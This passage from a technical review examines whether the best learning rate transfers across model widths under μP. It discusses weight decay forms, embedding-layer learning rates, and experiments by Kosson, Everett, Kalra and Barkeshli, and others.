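The main reason is that the number of tokens in a batch, B, is far larger than the number of inputs to a layer, M. Each update sums contributions from every token in the batch. A token's own contribution aligns with it fully, while each of the others aligns only by chance and is weaker by a factor of about √M. Together, these chance contributions are about √B times as large as a single one, so they dominate when B is much larger than M. Kosson and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch, which makes the combined chance contributions roughly 23 times as large as the token's own at width 2048. The update's alignment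 then depends on width in the same way as the alignment of random weights, and width cancels out of the ratio. Early in training, gradients from different tokens largely point in similar directions, so μP's assumption holds for a while.

Weight decay determines what happens next. Let ρ be the typical size of a weight. Decay lowers ρ² by about 2ηλρ² per step. Adam changes each weight by about η, and if the update is unrelated to the existing weights, it adds about η² to ρ². The weights stop growing when the two effects balance:

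2ηλρ² = η², so ρ = √(η/2λ)

The relative update is then

η/ρ = √(2ηλ)

Once the weights reach this equilibrium, the size of relative updates depends only on the product ηλ. Suppose the target is m = 16 times as wide as the proxy. Standard decay under μP divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, so relative updates become √16 = 4 times smaller. Because the alignment ratio is now the same at both widths, the wide model's outputs also change four times more slowly than the proxy's. A higher α compensates for this, so the best α rises with width. Independent decay keeps the decay per step constant, which is equivalent to multiplying λ by 16 in the standard form, so ηλ and the relative updates are the same at both widths.

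Kosson and colleagues call the goal of equal output changes a heuristic, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate will transfer. But other work has arrived at the same rule. *GQA-μP* (2026), which extends μP to a form of attention with shared keys and values, requires the decay, the gradient update and the weights to stay in proportion to one another, so λ should stay constant across model sizes when the learning rate does not multiply it. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) starts from the same equilibrium but chooses λ to keep the ratio of a layer's output size to its input size constant across widths.

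### The LLaMA experiments

Kosson and colleagues trained 20-layer models at five widths, up to 1 billion parameters, on about 21 billion tokens with a context of 4,096. They combined μP's learning-rate scaling with otherwise standard initialization and attention. The table gives the best base learning rate at each width, with the validation loss in parentheses:

| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
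|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 (4.030) | 0.008 (4.032) | 0.016 (4.037) |
| 256 | 0.008 (3.607) | 0.016 (3.597) | 0.032 (3.634) |
| 512 | 0.016 (3.263) | 0.032 (3.258) | 0.064 (3.283) |
| 1024 | 0.008 (2.991) | 0.032 (2.989) | 0.064 (3.012) |
| 2048 | 0.008 (2.801) | 0.064 (2.798) | 0.064 (2.815) |

With independent decay, the best learning rate was the same at widths 128 and 2048, while with standard decay it was eight times higher at width 2048 than at width 128. Independent decay therefore allows the proxy's rate to be reused, but it did not produce better models, since each width's best loss was nearly the same under both forms.

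The eightfold rise is much larger than Lingle's twofold drift, even though Lingle tested a 64-fold range of widths, compared with 16-fold for Kosson and colleagues. A difference in method may explain part of the gap. Lingle's α sets every layer's learning rate, including the embedding's. Kosson and colleagues fixed the rates of the embedding layer and norm gains at the proxy's best value and varied only the rates that μP scales. They warn that with a single rate for all layers, layers other than the hidden ones can become unstable at the high rates that the hidden layers need, which hides part of the shift. Lingle's results may therefore understate how much standard weight decay changes the best rate for the hidden layers.

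His workaround would have helped only partly in these models. Without weight decay, the proxy's best learning rate was 0.016, still only a quarter of the target's best rate with standard weight decay.

The team also tested the explanation more directly, using a variant of Lion that holds the size of the weights fixed so that the learning rate sets the relative update throughout training. In 100-step runs, the best relative update fell as width grew, much as μP predicts, but in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps it barely changed. This is good evidence that μP's assumption holds at the beginning of training but not afterward.

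The results were less clear for image classifiers. In ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, the learning rate again transferred better with independent decay than with standard decay, but the best learning rate shifted under both. Kosson and colleagues suspect that high learning rates also reduced overfitting in these networks, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

### μP as a form of warmup

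Kosson and colleagues argue that μP's lower learning rate helps by acting as an extra warmup, even if relative updates should be equal across widths for most of training. A wide model with a learning rate of η/16 and decay of 16λ has the same equilibrium as one with η and λ, but its first updates are 16 times smaller. This difference shrinks as the weights approach equilibrium, so the wide model takes small steps while the alignment ratio is high and larger ones after it has fallen.

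They tested this by removing μP's scaling and changing the learning-rate schedule instead. With the usual linear warmup over the first 10% of training, the best learning rate was 0.008 at width 128 and 0.004 at width 2048. Extending the linear warmup to 50% did not help. They then multiplied the learning rate by an extra factor that started at 1/m and rose exponentially to 1 halfway through training. With this change, the best rate was 0.008 at widths 128, 512 and 2048, as it was with μP and independent weight decay.

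The exponential warmup thus reproduced most of μP's benefit, but high learning rates were less stable than under μP, and the extra schedule may need its own tuning. At width 2048, the training loss was 2.808 with the exponential warmup, 2.792 with μP and 2.785 with neither. The plain schedule gave the best wide model once its learning rate had been tuned at that width, so the case for μP or the extra warmup here rests on transfer and stability.

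### Training without decay

Lingle's baseline had no weight decay, yet its best α stayed at 2⁻⁶ from width 128 to 2048. This appears to support μP's original derivation. Kosson and colleagues offer another interpretation, because the alignment ratio in their models fell to about 1 even without weight decay.

Without decay, the weights never reach an equilibrium and keep growing. If they start at size ρ₀ and the learning rate is constant, then after t steps

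relative update = 1/√(ρ₀²/η² + t)

Eventually t outweighs ρ₀²/η², and the relative update no longer depends on the learning rate. In Lingle's baseline at α = 2⁻⁶, ρ₀²/η² is 32 at width 128 and 512 at width 2048. The relative update therefore starts four times smaller in the wide model, as μP intends, but by step 50,000 of 125,000 the difference is about half a percent. This calculation ignores his learning-rate schedule, but it shows how relative updates can become equal across widths without independent decay.

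This is why training without decay falls between the two forms. Relative updates become similar across widths, as they do with independent decay, but they also keep shrinking, and the developer has less control over them. In the LLaMA experiments, the best learning rate without decay rose fourfold by width 512 and then stayed constant, and the loss was slightly worse at every width than with either form of decay. Omitting decay may not worsen the loss in short runs. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant benefit from decay in 2,000-step runs on 1 billion tokens.

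Lingle's baseline is therefore weaker evidence for μP's alignment assumption than it first appears, although it remains good evidence that the procedure works. Kosson and colleagues' account doesn't fully explain the baseline result either. The fourfold rise they found in models without decay would have been a full step on Lingle's grid, but he saw no such step. Unlike his, their models had trainable norm gains and a separately fixed embedding learning rate, and no experiment has yet isolated which of these differences matters.

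## Whether transfer needs the full set of μP rules

Transfer does not need all of μP's rules. Standard models keep their best base learning rate about as well as μP models do if the hidden layers' rate falls with width and the embedding layer's rate stays constant. A large 2024 study suggested this, and a 2026 study reached the same conclusion by testing every combination of the rules that separate μP from the standard parametrization.

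### Four parametrizations at up to 26.8 billion parameters

Three months after Lingle's first version appeared, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reported on tens of thousands of transformers trained at Google DeepMind. The study compared the standard parametrization, μP, and two others from theoretical work on very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and mean-field parametrizations. It tested each with plain gradient descent, Adam, and a version of Adam that multiplies every update by the size of the layer's existing weights.

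The models had 8 layers and widths from 128 to 16,384, with the widest twice as wide as Lingle's largest model. Each model was trained on only about 6.6 billion tokens, compared with 190 billion in Lingle's largest test. For the largest model, that is one token for every four parameters. The main runs also had no weight decay. These runs are therefore a stronger test of width than Lingle's, but a much weaker test of what happens late in training.

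μP assumes that changes in the earlier layers align with the unembedding weights, so it starts those weights at a size of 1/M instead of 1/√M. In the theory behind their study, Everett and colleagues assumed no such alignment, which makes the larger starting weights safe. Under that assumption, all four parametrizations have per-layer learning rates that keep the whole network learning at a steady pace as it widens.

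For the standard parametrization with Adam, these rates are constant for the embedding layer and fall as 1/M for the hidden and unembedding layers, as they did in Lingle's μP models. The remaining difference is the unembedding's initial variance, which is 1/M instead of μP's 1/M². Lingle had found that this change did not affect the best α.

Everett and colleagues swept the base learning rate at every width. In some runs they also gave the embedding, hidden and unembedding layers a constant multiplier each, which they tuned at width 1024 and reused at all other widths. With Adam, the largest models reached these losses:

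| Parametrization | One rate for all layers | Per-layer rates | Per-layer rates and tuned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| NTK | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 |

With per-layer rates and tuned multipliers, the best base learning rate barely changed with width in three of the four parametrizations. It scaled as width to the power −0.05 for standard models, −0.02 for NTK and −0.06 for μP. An exponent of −0.06 means that the best rate falls by about a quarter when width grows 128-fold. The mean-field exponent was 0.26, and Everett and colleagues traced part of that drift to epsilon, a tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update. Mean-field gradients shrink so quickly with width that epsilon becomes large relative to them. Their remedy is a variant of Adam without epsilon.

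The standard parametrization also gave the better models. A standard model with 15.3 billion parameters had a lower loss than the μP model with 26.8 billion. Everett and colleagues argue that the GPT-3 comparison in *Tensor Programs V* favored μP, because the μP model had per-layer learning rates and tuned multipliers while the standard baseline had neither. Lingle's standard models also lacked per-layer rates, so their divergence is stronger evidence against using one rate for all layers than against the standard starting weights.

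A lower loss did not always come with better transfer. When Everett and colleagues assumed that weight updates do not align with a layer's inputs either, in theory the hidden layers' learning rate needed to fall only as 1/√M. This lowered the largest μP model's loss from 2.599 to 2.590. But the best base rate then fell with width in the standard, NTK and μP models, with exponents between −0.58 and −0.69, so a developer could not have reused a small model's rate on a larger one. The alignment they measured during training was between the two assumptions and varied widely from step to step.

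The results also depend on the optimizer. With the version of Adam that scales updates to the size of the weights, a single learning rate for all layers gave a loss of 2.580 for the standard model and 2.574 for μP, close to the best result with ordinary Adam. Per-layer rates thus correct for how Adam sizes its steps, and most of that correction can be built into the optimizer instead.

### The embedding layer's learning rate

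Everett and colleagues changed the learning rates of several kinds of layer together, which leaves open which change matters most. Dayal Singh Kalra and Maissam Barkeshli took this up in May 2026, in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They wrote the standard parametrization so that its single learning rate falls as 1/M, as μP's hidden-layer rate does. Four differences then remain:

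| Setting | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | Falls as 1/M | Constant |
| Unembedding starting variance | 1/M | 1/M² |
| Learning rate of the norm gains | Falls as 1/M | Constant |
| Attention scale | 1/√D | 1/D |

The four differences have two options each, which makes 16 combinations. Kalra and Barkeshli trained 12-layer models with every combination at eight widths from 128 to 2048, using 20 learning rates and eight weight decay strengths. The main runs lasted 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens.

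To compare the combinations, they fitted a formula to the losses. With ν for the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, it is

loss = L∞ + A/M^a + ½ · C · M^c · (ν − ν\*)², where ν\* = ν∞ + B/M^b

The first two terms give the lowest loss at each width, and ν\* is the best learning rate, which settles toward a fixed value as width grows. The last term is the cost of missing it. They derived three measures from the fit:

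- The predictability error is the average squared gap between the formula and the measured losses. If it is large, the loss curves are too irregular for anyone to extrapolate from small models with confidence.
- The robustness exponent, κ = a − 2b + c, describes how the cost of a wrong learning rate changes with width. A rate copied from a small model misses the optimum by an amount that shrinks as 1/M^b, and the cost grows with the square of the miss. Relative to the loss that extra width can still remove, this cost changes as M^κ. It fades in wide models if κ is negative and grows if κ is positive.
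- The asymptotic loss gap is how much worse the fitted loss at unlimited width is than that of the best parametrization tested.

μP and the standard parametrization had similar loss gaps, and κ was strongly negative for both, at −2.64 for μP and −3.51 for the standard. They differed in predictability. The standard models trained unstably near their best learning rate, and their predictability error was about three times as large.

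Keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant removed that instability and made the standard parametrization match μP on all three measures. The reverse change, lowering the embedding layer's learning rate in μP models, made them unstable. These results support Lingle's untested suggestion about the embedding layer and may also explain why the best learning rate in his standard models fell so unevenly with width.

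When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the embedding layer's learning rate partway through training a μP model, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and earlier switches raised it more. Increasing that layer's learning rate early in training a standard model removed the instability. They don't have a full explanation, and they note that a layer that learns too slowly would not be expected to destabilize the others. In convolutional networks trained to classify images, a faster first layer also removed most of the standard parametrization's drift.

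The other rules compare with Lingle's results as follows.

Reducing the unembedding variance in standard models had a negligible effect. Raising it in μP models caused instability at small widths, but transfer held at larger ones, in line with Lingle's result. Kalra and Barkeshli think warmup compensates for the difference by steering training away from the sharply curved regions of the loss that large initial weights produce. Warmup was important for μP generally. With a warmup of 1% to 5% of training, the loss curves were too noisy to show transfer, but they were much smoother at 10%.

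**Norm gains.** Kalra and Barkeshli found that training the gains more slowly under μP made almost no difference. Training them faster in standard models raised the predictability error about tenfold, although those models had the best fitted loss at unlimited width. The μP result is hard to reconcile with Lingle's, because their μP models transferred well with constant-learning-rate gains, which broke transfer in his. They did not test his remedy of removing the gains.

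**Attention scale.** Changing this setting alone made transfer brittle in both standard and μP models. κ rose to 0.51 when standard models used 1/D and to 0.88 when μP models used 1/√D. Lingle also saw transfer fail with 1/√D, but his best learning rate rose with width, whereas here it fell. His failure disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic, so the two failures may have different causes. The scale alone doesn't determine whether transfer works, because the standard models with a fast embedding layer also used 1/√D and transferred well.

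The exact values of κ warrant some caution because the exponent b counts twice in κ and is hard to estimate when the best learning rate barely moves. In such cases, the formula fits almost equally well whether the rate settled long ago or never changes. Kalra and Barkeshli assume the first and cap b at 2. That choice alone can shift κ by as much as 4, more than the difference between μP's two values.

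Increasing weight decay steadily lowered the predictability error of the unstable combinations, but never to the level of the stable ones. In runs of fixed length, it also raised the asymptotic loss gap, from about 0.01 to about 1 at the strongest settings. A standard model with both μP's embedding learning rate and its attention scale transferred reliably without weight decay.

This result is compatible with Kosson and colleagues' finding that the form of weight decay decides whether transfer lasts, although the two seem to conflict. Each team had already adopted the setting that the other identified as crucial. Kalra and Barkeshli kept the decay per step the same at every width, so they never tested the standard form, which weakens as models widen. Kosson and colleagues held the embedding layer's learning rate fixed in all their models, so they never tested a low one.

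Kalra and Barkeshli tested models of fixed depth with at most about 1 billion parameters, using one dataset, AdamW and a single random seed per setting. The main result is still fairly secure, because it holds both when they add the fast embedding rate to standard models and when they remove it from μP models. It also agrees with the rates that worked best for Everett and colleagues in much wider models.

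### Fitting a formula for the learning rate

A developer can also skip the theory, find the best learning rate for several small models and fit a formula that predicts it for a large one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published such a formula in 2024, and Lingle notes in a later series of blog posts, *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, that developers use these formulas in practice. This approach overlaps with μP because a developer can build the fitted relationship between size and best rate into the parametrization, which leaves a base rate that is roughly constant across model sizes. μP takes its exponents from theory instead of from data.

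Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. They swept the learning rate on models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on about 120 billion tokens. In the resulting formula, the best rate is proportional to

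N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D here is the number of training tokens. Ten times as many parameters lowers the best rate by about 40%, and ten times as many tokens lowers it by about 55%. For the μP models, they tuned the learning rate and the size of the starting weights on a 2-billion-parameter proxy. They then applied μP with published extensions for depth, weight decay and training length.

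The target models had 4 billion and 12 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the models with the fitted rate did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. After a further 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU and 42.8% on CMMLU with the fitted rate, compared with 42.2% and 40.6% with μP.

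These results are evidence against the extended μP recipe as a whole, but weak evidence about transfer across width. The 4-billion-parameter target was only 1.5 times as wide as its proxy, and the 12-billion-parameter target was twice as wide, while Lingle tested a 64-fold range of widths. The targets also trained for longer than the proxy, and the larger target was deeper, so the rules for training length and depth could have caused the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues did not sweep the learning rate on the μP targets. A sweep would have shown whether the transferred rate was wrong or μP's other settings produced a worse model.

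They also found that tuning separate rates for the embedding, hidden, output and routing layers gave no significant gain over one well-chosen rate, which seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the final losses were within 0.01 of each other, even though the best embedding rate was about twice the shared one. One likely reason is that these models were at most 768 wide, so a rate that suited the hidden layers was not yet very low for the embedding layer. The models also normalized their queries and keys before multiplying them. When Zhou and colleagues left this step out of their measurement of attention scores, the scores grew with width as *Tensor Programs V* had described. This suggests that newer architectures already prevent some of the problems that μP was meant to solve.

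Fitted formulas can also mispredict the best learning rate. Lingle tested them at 4.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The prediction for a Llama-style model was off by more than a factor of four. Switching to independent weight decay and normalized queries and keys did not help, and the prediction for a design with additional norm gains was off by about a factor of ten. Removing the gains eliminated most of the error. The formula in that last test was fitted to models with at most 368 million parameters and about 1 billion tokens, so it extrapolated roughly 13-fold in size and 100-fold in data. Lingle compared its prediction with the best rate from an earlier sweep. The match is only approximate because that sweep used a different dataset and batch size. Even so, norm gains appear to make the best learning rate hard to predict by either method.

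### Settings outside Lingle's tests

Developers usually give larger models more data, but Lingle's comparisons did not cover this case. Kalra and Barkeshli repeated their experiments with 20 tokens per parameter. Without weight decay, κ stayed negative for most combinations. As they strengthened the decay, κ rose toward zero, and μP's best learning rate drifted downward with width.

The number of training steps explains much of this. Parameters grow roughly as M², so with a fixed batch size the number of steps does too. If the decay per step stays constant, the weights average over a fixed number of recent updates, which is a smaller share of training as M grows. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found support for keeping this share constant, which implies that decay per step should fall as 1/M². When Kalra and Barkeshli tried that, the drift shrank, but the shape of the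 loss curves changed with width. They leave open which rule is right.

The learning rate also needs a correction for longer training. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* finds that the best rate for nGPT scales as the number of tokens to the power −1/3, so eight times as much data halves it. Zhou and colleagues get nearly the same exponent, −0.35, with a very different architecture. Everett and colleagues also expect the rate to have to fall faster with width when data grow with model size. A developer who tunes a proxy on a short run therefore needs a rule for training length as well as μP's rules for width.

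Some newer language models combine attention with state-space layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The theory behind μP does not cover some operations in these layers. Seo, Lee and colleagues (October 2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, nevertheless found that the original μP rules worked. They tested seven designs, five of them hybrids, at widths 256, 512 and 1024, and the best base learning rate was the same in all 21 cases. Under the standard parametrization, it shifted with width in every design. It also shifted under rules that other researchers had derived specifically for state-space layers.

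The result held in sweeps of models with up to 1.24 billion parameters and in a version of Nvidia's hybrid model Nemotron-H. It held even though the models failed the usual test of a correct μP implementation, which checks that activations stay the same size as width grows. Seo and colleagues attribute this to Adam, which evens out the very different gradient sizes in attention and state-space layers. But most of their sweeps used only 16 million to 164 million tokens, and neighboring learning rates differed by about a factor of three. Kosson and colleagues' results suggest that problems with weight decay would appear only in longer runs.

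Developers' documented use of μP is mixed. Cerebras used it for some of its models, but according to Seo and colleagues, developers of hybrids generally tune each model size separately, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-H. Falcon-H1's developers tuned 35 multipliers for individual components of their hybrid family, which has models with up to 34 billion parameters, but mainly to improve stability and performance rather than to transfer a learning rate.

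Transfer can also fail because of double descent, a cause unrelated to architecture. In double descent, a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises around the size at which it can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Kalra and Barkeshli, in *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent*, report that the best learning rate for test performance changes sharply around this size but stays fairly consistent on either side. Weight decay and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, each made transfer more reliable. The risk is greatest when a small proxy cannot fit the training data and the large target can, as may happen with many passes over a small dataset.
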